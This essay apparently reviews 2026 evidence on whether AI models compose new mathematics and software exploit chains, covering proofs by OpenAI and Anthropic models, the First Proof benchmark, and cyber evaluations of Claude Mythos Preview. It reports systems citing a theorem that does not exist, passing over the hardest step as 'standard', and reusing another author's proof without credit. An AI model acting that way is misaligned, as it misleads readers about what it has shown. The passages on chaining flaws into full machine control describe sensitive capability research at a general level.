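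The detour makes it less plausible that the model simply retrieved the proof. The relevant theorem had been in the literature for years, but the model did not connect it with the problem when it first described what it needed. The model also had no verifier to reject the bad calculation, so it tested the idea against the known upper bound, which looks like pruning.

Shankar says most of the model's thoughts were attempts to find a counterexample, and that once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. He sees some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. But OpenAI's rewriting may have made the search look more orderly than it was.

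### How long a hint would an expert need?

In his comments in the companion paper, Gowers proposed a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, which his group in Cambridge calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Gowers's version, the hint length mentioned earlier, is the length in bits of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct the proof.

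The simple version has a loophole, because an expert who lacks a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possible hints. Gowers therefore suggests something like

difficulty = 2^k + t

where t is now the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hint. Suppose an expert needs 5,000 hours with no hint, 1,000 hours with a 10-bit hint and 10 hours with a 20-bit hint, and that each possible hint costs an hour to try. The totals are 5,001, 2,024 and 1,048,586, so the 10-bit hint gives the best measure of the difficulty. Gowers acknowledges that the formula still needs adjusting, for example to count the time spent exploring the tree of possible hints.

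He imagines the hints as parts of an exam question, with common types of advice listed in a book under short codes. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the size of the prime ideals bounded.

The hint to look for a counterexample is worth one bit if a proof and a counterexample seem equally likely. Gowers says it is worth more than that, because he had thought about the problem a little and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. If experts had given a counterexample a 5 percent chance, for instance, the hint would be worth about 4.3 bits. Generalizing the best construction is standard advice, and the Gaussian integers lead fairly naturally to other number fields. Sawin, who suggested the last hint, thought it would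 have helped a great deal but probably would not have reduced the rest to an exercise.

Gowers suspects that the hints are fairly short in total, because experts could look up many of the remaining ideas. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, which asks how few different distances n points can determine, brought several surprising tools into the field, and he guesses that its hints would be quite a bit longer. He says he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has measured either length. Experts who have seen a proof can't forget it, so measuring the lengths now would be difficult.

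One reason Gowers made the comparison is that he had misunderstood Bubeck on a call and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He thought this might mean that mathematicians would soon no longer be needed. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation if a person had written it. He saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explored possible hints much less efficiently than people do, but by August he suspected that models lack a "nose" for progress.

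### Why people had missed it

The problem was not obscure. Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Thomas Bloom explains the failure with four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet at once:

- spend significant time on the conjecture
- seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős believed it
- expect other number fields to be worth the effort
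- know enough class field theory to recognise that suitable towers exist

If each condition held independently for one mathematician in ten, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. As Bloom says, the model met them partly through breadth of knowledge and partly through patience. This is close to the explanation that a model's advantage comes from what it has read and how much it tries.

Sawin adds a mathematical reason. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. This gives essentially the same bound as the grid, whatever the field's degree. A mathematician who tested fields one by one would therefore see no improvement and no reason to think that the degree mattered. The bound improves only if the degree grows while the primes stay bounded.

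Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto came fairly close. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he looked for a counterexample using varying number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary". Such a construction involves many choices, including how large to make the primes and the box and how much splitting to require, and attempts take a long time and often fail. He dropped the problem without making progress. His experience is a check on Gowers's estimate, because an expert who had the first two hints and had at least thought of letting the degree grow still didn't find the proof.

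Wood believes that experts with the right mix of knowledge would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one together as they later spent on the model's proof. She adds that without that proof, nobody had a particular reason to bring them together. Her scenario also gives the experts a hint that the model didn't have, because they would be looking specifically for a counterexample. OpenAI's prompt, which another AI had written, asked for either a proof or a disproof without favouring one. Such a hint can matter a good deal. Bloom told New Scientist, in a remark quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

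### How much was luck?

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its model could solve the problem with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI reports that the model succeeded about half the time with the most computing. That is too often for the proof to be a lucky sample from thousands of attempts, since two independent attempts would have about a 75 percent chance of at least one success. The model may still have searched at length within each attempt.

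Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, soon found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. This suggests that the public model already had much of the ability to carry out the construction but needed some direction. In Gowers's terms, the stronger model could supply a few more bits by itself.

Luck also played a part in the choice of problem. OpenAI ran its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and this one happened to have an unexpected answer that was provable with existing tools. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that the model was lucky to find a case where experts had tried and missed something, though he guessed that such cases would be fairly common. Wood warns that we can't tell from one success how often models have wrongly claimed a proof.

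There was also more than one way to succeed. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, refutes Erdős's most precise version of the conjecture with a weaker bound,

n^(1 + c·log log log n / log log n)

It uses units, which are integers of a field whose reciprocals are also integers, while OpenAI's model used fractions built from split primes. The model's published chain of thought includes a similar idea and an estimate of about the same kind of advantage, so the model apparently came close to a different solution before it found its own. A search tree is easier to search when several branches lead to a solution than when only one does.

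### What the model had to compose

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the proof AI-assisted, according to Computational Complexity. People did choose the problem, check the answer and improve the presentation. But by OpenAI's account, they began to examine the solution only after an automated grader had rated it as probably correct, so the model had already joined the parts by then.

A defender of approximate retrieval could say, with some truth, that the model took Erdős's proof as a template and replaced the Gaussian integers with a larger field. Bloom calls the construction a natural generalization, though a highly non-trivial one. But the replacement breaks the old proof in several places. Erdős didn't have to deal with ideal classes, because the Gaussian integers have unique factorization. He needed no higher-dimensional box because they form a grid in the plane, and no tower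 because he used only one field. The parts of the new proof interlock, in that changing one forced the model to change or add the others until they worked together. This makes the proof strong evidence of composition, even if every piece were old.

The proof is weaker evidence that models can build large structures. The tower was already a large, assembled block in the literature, and the model had to adapt it and join it to perhaps half a dozen others. Wang notes that the simplified argument takes only a few pages for a reader who knows some algebraic number theory. A model that can do this might still fail at a proof with hundreds of new connections. Litt observes that many mathematicians work on long programmes rather than single problems like this one.

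The proof also doesn't show how the model chose its direction. Patience, breadth and good judgement would all have helped, but a rewritten summary can't show how much each contributed. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such difficult constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed. If so, the advantage comes partly from keeping track of many choices that depend on each other, and not just from making many guesses.

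Mathematicians have already built on the idea. Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques to refute the sum-product conjecture, another problem associated with Erdős, and Terence Tao analysed the constructions in a blog post, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applies number fields of this kind to another question and credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive new step. Benson-Tilsen could fairly reply that the original proof introduced no new concept, but it did combine old ones in a new way that people and at least one other model have found useful.

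## Theorems proved since, and whether their methods are new

Mathematicians could trace the parts of the unit distance proof because it is short and written in ordinary mathematical language. Many later proofs are neither, and AI companies seldom publish the prompts and failed attempts behind them. The clearest evidence comes from two tests, in May and June 2026, in which mathematicians outside the companies chose the problems.

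### A new part for a student's proof

On 8 May, shortly before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, Gowers described giving ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions by the mathematician Mel Nathanson. One concerned how many different sums a set of k whole numbers can produce when every pair is added, including each number with itself. For four numbers, the fewest possible is 7, from {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the most is 10, from {0, 1, 4, 6}. Nathanson had shown that sets of k numbers below 2ᵏ can produce every count in between, and asked whether smaller numbers would be enough. In 17 minutes the model lowered the limit to roughly k². As Gowers reads it, Nathanson's argument combines powers of 2 with an evenly spaced sequence, and the model replaced the powers of 2 with a well-known, more compact set.

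Sums of h numbers were harder. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which counts are possible when k is large. His building blocks included series such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, whose terms grow exponentially. Their sums coincide in a controlled way. For example, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 equals 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, and the same happens further along the series. A replacement with smaller numbers would need such coincidences and hardly any others for the rest of the proof to work, and Rajagopal did not know whether one existed.

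ChatGPT started with r numbers, u₁ to uᵣ, chosen so that sums of up to h² of them never coincide except by reordering. It then added zero and four times each number:

{0, u₁, …, uᵣ, 4u₁, …, 4uᵣ}

Each u gives one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, and there are few others. With h = 4 and a set of 201 numbers, the largest term of the series has 120 digits, while the largest number in the replacement has about 33.

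Methods for choosing the numbers u date from 1938 and 1963, but Rajagopal said the idea of using them here was, as far as he could tell, "completely original". He said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two, and the model found it in less than an hour. This is composition on a small scale, because the new part had to meet conditions set by an existing proof. However, Rajagopal's proof supplied most of the structure, and he had given a substantial hint by asking, through Gowers, whether sets of this kind existed. Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics.

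### Ten unpublished problems

Mathematicians at Stanford, Berkeley and other universities run First Proof, which tests AI systems on problems that people have solved but not published. Nature describes First Proof's second batch as the first test to combine research-level problems, answers that were not in the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. In preliminary trials with a 30-minute limit, several leading models solved none of them. The organisers then ran four systems themselves, without human help during the runs. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

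| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, no added harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems gave passing answers to seven of the problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system, ProofCouncil, with "six or seven" because a technical fault stopped it from answering a problem that ChatGPT solved alone. Technical faults also affected Momus. ProofCouncil's harness raised the score by one or two problems at 27 times the cost, so most of the score came from the model itself.

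The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether a system could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked for four or five months on a problem about lattices and considered their argument rather novel. ChatGPT solved the problem with the same general strategy, for $11. Larry Guth spent about two weeks of part-time work solving a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, but no system made substantial progress on it. A referee said ProofCouncil had found some of Guth's ideas, "but not the most novel idea".

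ProofCouncil's best answer was to a question about the long-run behaviour of a heat equation with random disturbances. A team with different kinds of expertise had already solved it in four to five weeks. ProofCouncil used one of the team's tools, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. This is good evidence that a system can make a new combination in a technical field without a person suggesting it.

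On another problem, the systems missed the type of connection that Patel expects a well-read mind to make. The problem was to determine when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones is likely enough to reach its average. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had solved part of it by noticing a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old statement about how many subsets of a list have a non-negative sum. They considered this link the most important element of their proof. ProofCouncil derived a criterion that is a case of the conjecture after a trivial rescaling, but it did not make the connection. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to settle many more cases. Its answer still passed because the mathematics was correct and one family of cases appeared to be new.

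### Why citations matter

The systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Richard Schwartz had recently solved an old problem about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and for First Proof he restated it in terms of different maps so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved the new version, all by translating his proof. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the same behaviour in a person would count as plagiarism.

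If a model joins two ideas and cites neither, a reader may credit it with inventing both. In Schwartz's problem, the old proof already contained the dependent parts, correctly put together, so the model had to adapt a structure rather than assemble one. Adapting it still took some skill, because steps that are valid for one type of map can fail for another. In the second half of its answer, ProofCouncil also built an example from six triangles that surprised the referees. Only someone who knew Schwartz's paper could separate this construction from the adapted proof.

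False citations cause the opposite mistake, because they make a missing step look like a known one. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT deduced the result from an equivalent theorem that it attributed to one of his earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. A reader who trusted that citation would think the model had assembled a complete proof from known results, when the step connecting them was missing. The referees repeatedly found systems that worked out the routine parts of a proof in detail and passed over the hardest step as "standard".

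Alessandro Masullo avoided AI while developing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, partly because he worried that a model might use his ideas without credit, according to his former adviser Brian Conrad. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Conrad from the New York Times.

### Counterexamples from the summer

In July, Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant measures how much a map stretches area near each point (or volume, in higher dimensions). For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) of the plane has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it.

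A counterexample can be a map with constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place. Finding one is difficult because all the varying terms of the determinant must cancel, and a single coefficient can affect many of them, so the coefficients can't be chosen independently. A computer can check the finished map in moments, but the check doesn't explain why the map exists. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", well enough to regenerate the result from the idea.

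Some of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August can't be established by a quick calculation. For instance, a proof that a group is not sofic has to rule out every sufficiently close approximation of the group by permutations of finite sets.

The result on coloured triangles is also more than an arrangement of a few known blocks. A simple construction colours the links between 2ᵏ points with k colours and no single-coloured triangle. Each point gets a different string of k binary digits, and each link gets a colour according to the first place where its two strings differ. A single-coloured triangle would need three strings that all differ from one another in the same place, which is impossible with only two digits. Better blocks can replace the digits, and combining blocks multiplies the numbers of points and adds the numbers of colours. Five points need only two colours, so combining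 copies of that block gives about 2.24ᵏ points. But copies of any fixed block produce only exponential growth. To beat that, OpenAI's model needed an unlimited supply of better blocks or a different kind of construction.

It is still unclear whether the methods are new. Gowers's impression, described earlier, was that a specialist with a small hint could have found such proofs. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI published formal proofs in Lean and a model-written reconstruction of how each proof came together, but he would also have liked to see the prompts. Without them, it is hard to say how much of a hint the model received.

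### Navier–Stokes, with and without a push

One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth. In September OpenAI's agents proved that the speed of a fluid can become infinite in finite time if an outside force pushes it. According to Scientific American, this solves the prize problem as written, but many experts had in mind the version without a force, and it was unclear whether the method could be extended to that version.

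On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper, also produced with the help of AI, on that version. In their result, a fluid that starts out calm reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. The proof depends on a numerical certificate, which their repository still listed as unreleased in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

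Buckmaster insists that the key ideas behind the forced result belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof had circulated before the announcement, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all allegations. If Buckmaster is right about the ideas, the September proof shows that a large group of agents can complete a difficult programme, but it is much weaker evidence that they can devise one.

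### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, counts more than 350 findings, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn.

The most famous result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis says that the important zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2, while the weaker version says only that their real parts stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrows higher up. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

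Jonathan Keating of Oxford never expected to see the result in his lifetime, but many of the ideas in the proof were familiar. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses things people "had toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. That description closely fits composition from known parts, and it suggests that the proof would fail Gowers's cap-set test, which requires a truly surprising method.

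### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof did not build on Claude's August result about the share of zeros on the critical line. James Maynard of Oxford had told Scientific American that those approaches could not lead to the full hypothesis.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, and describes it as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps:

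1. The estimate concerns a sum that compares the actual distribution of the primes with the expected one. For any small ε, certain positive combinations of such sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε). The bound holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y.
2. A zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would make such a combination swing by about x^β. If β is 0.6, for example, one can choose ε = 0.01. The bound is then x^0.59, which a swing of x^0.6 eventually exceeds. So there is no such zero.
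3. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. If there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left either.

The difficulty is in the first step, which derives from a method of Sergei Stepanov. He counted the solutions of certain equations by building a function that has a repeated zero at every solution. If the function has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, and each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 solutions. The method's strength comes from this repetition, called multiplicity. But multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because finding repeated zeros involves differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the required sense.

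Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as enough to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but adds that in hindsight it could hardly have been anything else. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to build objects that must be highly divisible yet cannot be large. For instance, a nonzero whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million. The construction has to control divisibility and size together, because the argument needs both.

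The choice of direction was mostly Alpöge's, but Claude did much of the work of fitting the proof together. In a simpler setting, Alpöge had found a way to combine two quite different ideas, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. An earlier AI result supplied part of the starting point, since he had recognised an argument in OpenAI's October release as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the collaboration to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". But Alpöge writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so he could hardly have designed those parts in detail.

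The length of the proof is a poor measure of its complexity. Alpöge admitted that the original 17 million lines of Lean are "full of garbage". Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages and began with the fact that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version, also made with Claude, that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed independent proof checkers.

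The number of parts that depend on one another is a better indication of complexity. Rubinstein's guide for human readers reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements, which it leaves to the Lean proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador estimates that the steps span about 12 fields of mathematics and that 29 percent of the links between steps join different fields. Both figures are the highest among the five proofs he compared, which include that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and his program assigned steps to fields by the names of files and results. Still, the proof is much stronger evidence than the unit distance proof is that models can help build large interlocking structures.

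Specialists are not yet sure how new the method is. On first inspection, Keating thought the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. In March, Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. According to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao still thought in October, 35 days before the announcement, that the problem needed something beyond current AI. Zador's impression is that the proof needed no new type of mathematics. If that is right, the proof would be Tao's second possibility, a new connection, and a very large example of what Patel had said was missing.

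The Riemann proof is also the strongest candidate so far to pass the cap-set test. The idea of the chain seems to have been surprising beforehand and natural afterwards, at least to Alpöge. Others have already begun to extend the method. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a version for the zeta functions of further families of number systems, although its formal proof assumes three outside results. However, mathematicians could absorb the cap-set proof quickly, while they are still trying to work out which parts of the Riemann proof are essential. Alpöge expects short arguments fairly soon, which would make it much easier to see whether the central idea is new or a skilful extension of Stepanov's.

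In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, writing as Persiflage (2026), used a different comparison, borrowed from Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge finds the book with the proof in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf. Calegari later agreed with a reader that this wording understates Alpöge's role. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the search. Such a library contains vastly more nonsense than mathematics, so nobody finds a 76,000-line proof there without a very good idea of where to look.

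### An operator with no invariant subspace

On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that solves the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which transform the vectors of a space linearly. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with notions of length and angle) has a closed invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. Claude built an operator that has none.

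The operator is the limit of a sequence of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), Claude's construction uses small disturbances to join nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. The limit has no nontrivial invariant subspace, even though every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions has one. The disturbances must be large enough to break up the invariant subspaces but small enough for the sequence to converge.

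CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that Claude's idea came from an OpenAI manuscript of 27 September on a weaker problem, about hyperinvariant subspaces. A hyperinvariant subspace must be invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one. Such subspaces are rarer, so it is easier to build an operator without any. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had a proof of the stronger result by 14 November. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces decades earlier, but on more general Banach spaces, where angles need not be defined.

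The Lean version has only 3,640 lines. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that it proves the Hilbert-space statement and passes three proof checkers. Specialists have had only a few days to study the ideas, and comparing the proof with OpenAI's manuscript will be most informative. If the manuscript already contained the method of joining the pieces, Claude mainly adjusted a working structure to meet a stricter requirement, much as ChatGPT did with Rajagopal's proof. If Claude had to redesign that method, the proof is a more impressive composition than its length suggests.

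### How many problems did the models fail to solve?

Failed attempts usually go unreported. Willison points out that OpenAI gave the cost of each of its ten August results, less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent as much on without solving. If it tried 12 problems, its model succeeded 83 percent of the time. If it tried 1,000, the rate was 1 percent, and the attempts would still have cost at most about $2 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. Either way, the ten proofs are correct and are equally good evidence that the model can compose, but if it tried 1,000 problems, we should be much less confident that it will solve the next one.

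Companies can also select among attempts at the same problem. For some problems in First Proof's first batch, in February, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. The second batch avoided this because the organisers ran the systems and published every result. Its results probably underestimate how well models would do on typical research problems, though, because the organisers had looked for problems that standard approaches would not solve. AlphaEvolve's results are also known for all 67 problems in its trial. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short of it for 8. The improvements were small, however, and a specialist could perhaps have obtained any one of them in a few months.

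As Zvi notes, one could reasonably suspect that AI's earlier successes came on famous problems that happened to suit it. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test. The companies may still have tried other famous problems without telling anyone. A list of the problems their models failed to solve, with the computing spent on each, would reveal more about the limits of these systems than another list of successes.

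## Software exploits as evidence

Attacks on software are another kind of construction that testers can check by running them, and here testers usually publish the failed attempts too. A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something the program should forbid, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw. Modern systems have several layers of defence, so a single flaw is rarely enough, and attackers link several into an exploit chain.

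### What holds a chain together

Suppose an attacker with no access wants to control a machine, and needs four steps:

| Step | What it needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what any outsider can do | A fact that the system keeps secret |
| 2 | That fact, while it is still true | The ability to make one small forbidden change |
| 3 | That ability, on a system that is still running | Control of one restricted program |
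| 4 | Control of that program | Control of the whole machine |

An exploit chain is a composition in which each step has to leave the system in the state that the next one requires. If the second step restarts the system, the secret learned in the first step may change, making that step useless. If the third step needs a larger change than the second can make, the attacker has to find a different second step, which may depend on a different secret. A difficult chain is therefore a structure whose steps depend on one another.

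The target is often unique as well. Different versions of a program have different flaws and arrange their data differently, so a chain that works on one may fail on the next. If nobody knew about the flaws before the model found them, its training data can't have contained the chain. The result is also easy to judge, for example by hiding a secret file and seeing whether the model copies it.

However, the model can run the system while it works and test some steps separately, which shortens the search because it doesn't have to find every step at once. These tests are only partly reliable, because a step may work by itself and still leave the system in a state where the next step can't work. Even so, an attacker often gets more feedback along the way than a mathematician does.

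### Finding a flaw and building on it

Finding a flaw may require little more than recall. Many flaws are new instances of well-known mistakes, such as failing to check the length of an input, and a model that has read thousands of examples can recognise another. Chaining flaws into an attack requires working out what each one makes possible on the target system and whether that is enough for the next step.

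Older models could often trigger a software flaw but not build further steps from it. ExploitBench tests models on 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and grades 16 separate capabilities on the way to full control. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Mythos Preview Surpasses SCONE-bench Results in Smart Contract Exploitation*, Anthropic found that every model could trigger the flaws it was given. Only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress in building further steps inside the engine's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do.

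The two abilities overlap, because some flaws are themselves combinations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that consisted of two mistakes. The first was harmless by itself. The second could do damage only if a number met two seemingly contradictory conditions, and the first mistake made it possible to meet both. A search for familiar mistakes, one at a time, would probably have ruled both out.

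### Claude Mythos Preview and the two Firefox bugs

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly because it was so good at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness. The researchers put the model in an isolated container with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test its guess. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this work.

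In nearly a dozen cases, the model chained two, three or sometimes four flaws in Linux to get complete control of a machine from an ordinary account. In one case, the first two flaws supplied information needed to exploit the third. The model also found and joined the building blocks of exploits for several web browsers by itself, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to extend some of these into longer chains. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that this ability to combine building blocks into complete attacks worried them most. Most of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not examine the chains.

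More is known about a test on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the browser, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic sorted the resulting crashes into 50 groups and gave each model five attempts per group, or 250 attempts per model. To succeed, a model had to use a crash to gain enough control to copy a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts (72.4 percent) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8 percent.

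There are two objections to the 72.4 percent figure. The first is that the models attacked a test copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and other defences, according to Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanied the model. An attack on an ordinary Firefox user would have needed further steps, so the test covered only part of a full attack.

The second objection, that almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, is more serious. When Anthropic removed the crashes that came from those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4 percent. But according to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card, Mythos Preview still got at least partial control in 85.2 percent of attempts. It usually completed the early part of the work but rarely the rest. The 181 successes are better understood as a few constructions that the model could repeat reliably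 than as 181 different ones. Over both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

The model's focus on two bugs also counts in its favour, because it chose them itself. It kept arriving at the same pair from different starting crashes, which suggests good judgement about which flaws to pursue. Anthropic suspects that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the same pair but could not build anything with them. Sonnet did better without those two bugs, apparently because it then explored the others more thoroughly. In this case the weaker model could prune but not compose, the opposite of what we would expect on the third view.

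Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tested the model on flaws in Firefox and Windows that became public after its training data ended. The model could study the published patches, which show where a flaw is, but it had no exploit to remember. It produced its first working demonstration against Windows in 31 minutes.

### How large was the jump?

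*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

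The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

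Partner companies were more impressed by how the model used the flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that it could chain minor flaws into a serious exploit. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it found no new classes of flaw. These assessments are what we would expect if models had been able to recall the relevant patterns for some time and had recently become much better at building with them.

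### A network with no planted route

Most simulated networks for testing hackers contain a route that the designers planted. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on one such network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If errors were independent, that success rate would mean it got each step right about 96 percent of the time.

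The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive research, with separate areas for ordinary business, administration and research. The designers secured it against attack and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started without login credentials or internet access and were told only to gain administrative control of the research area.

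On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

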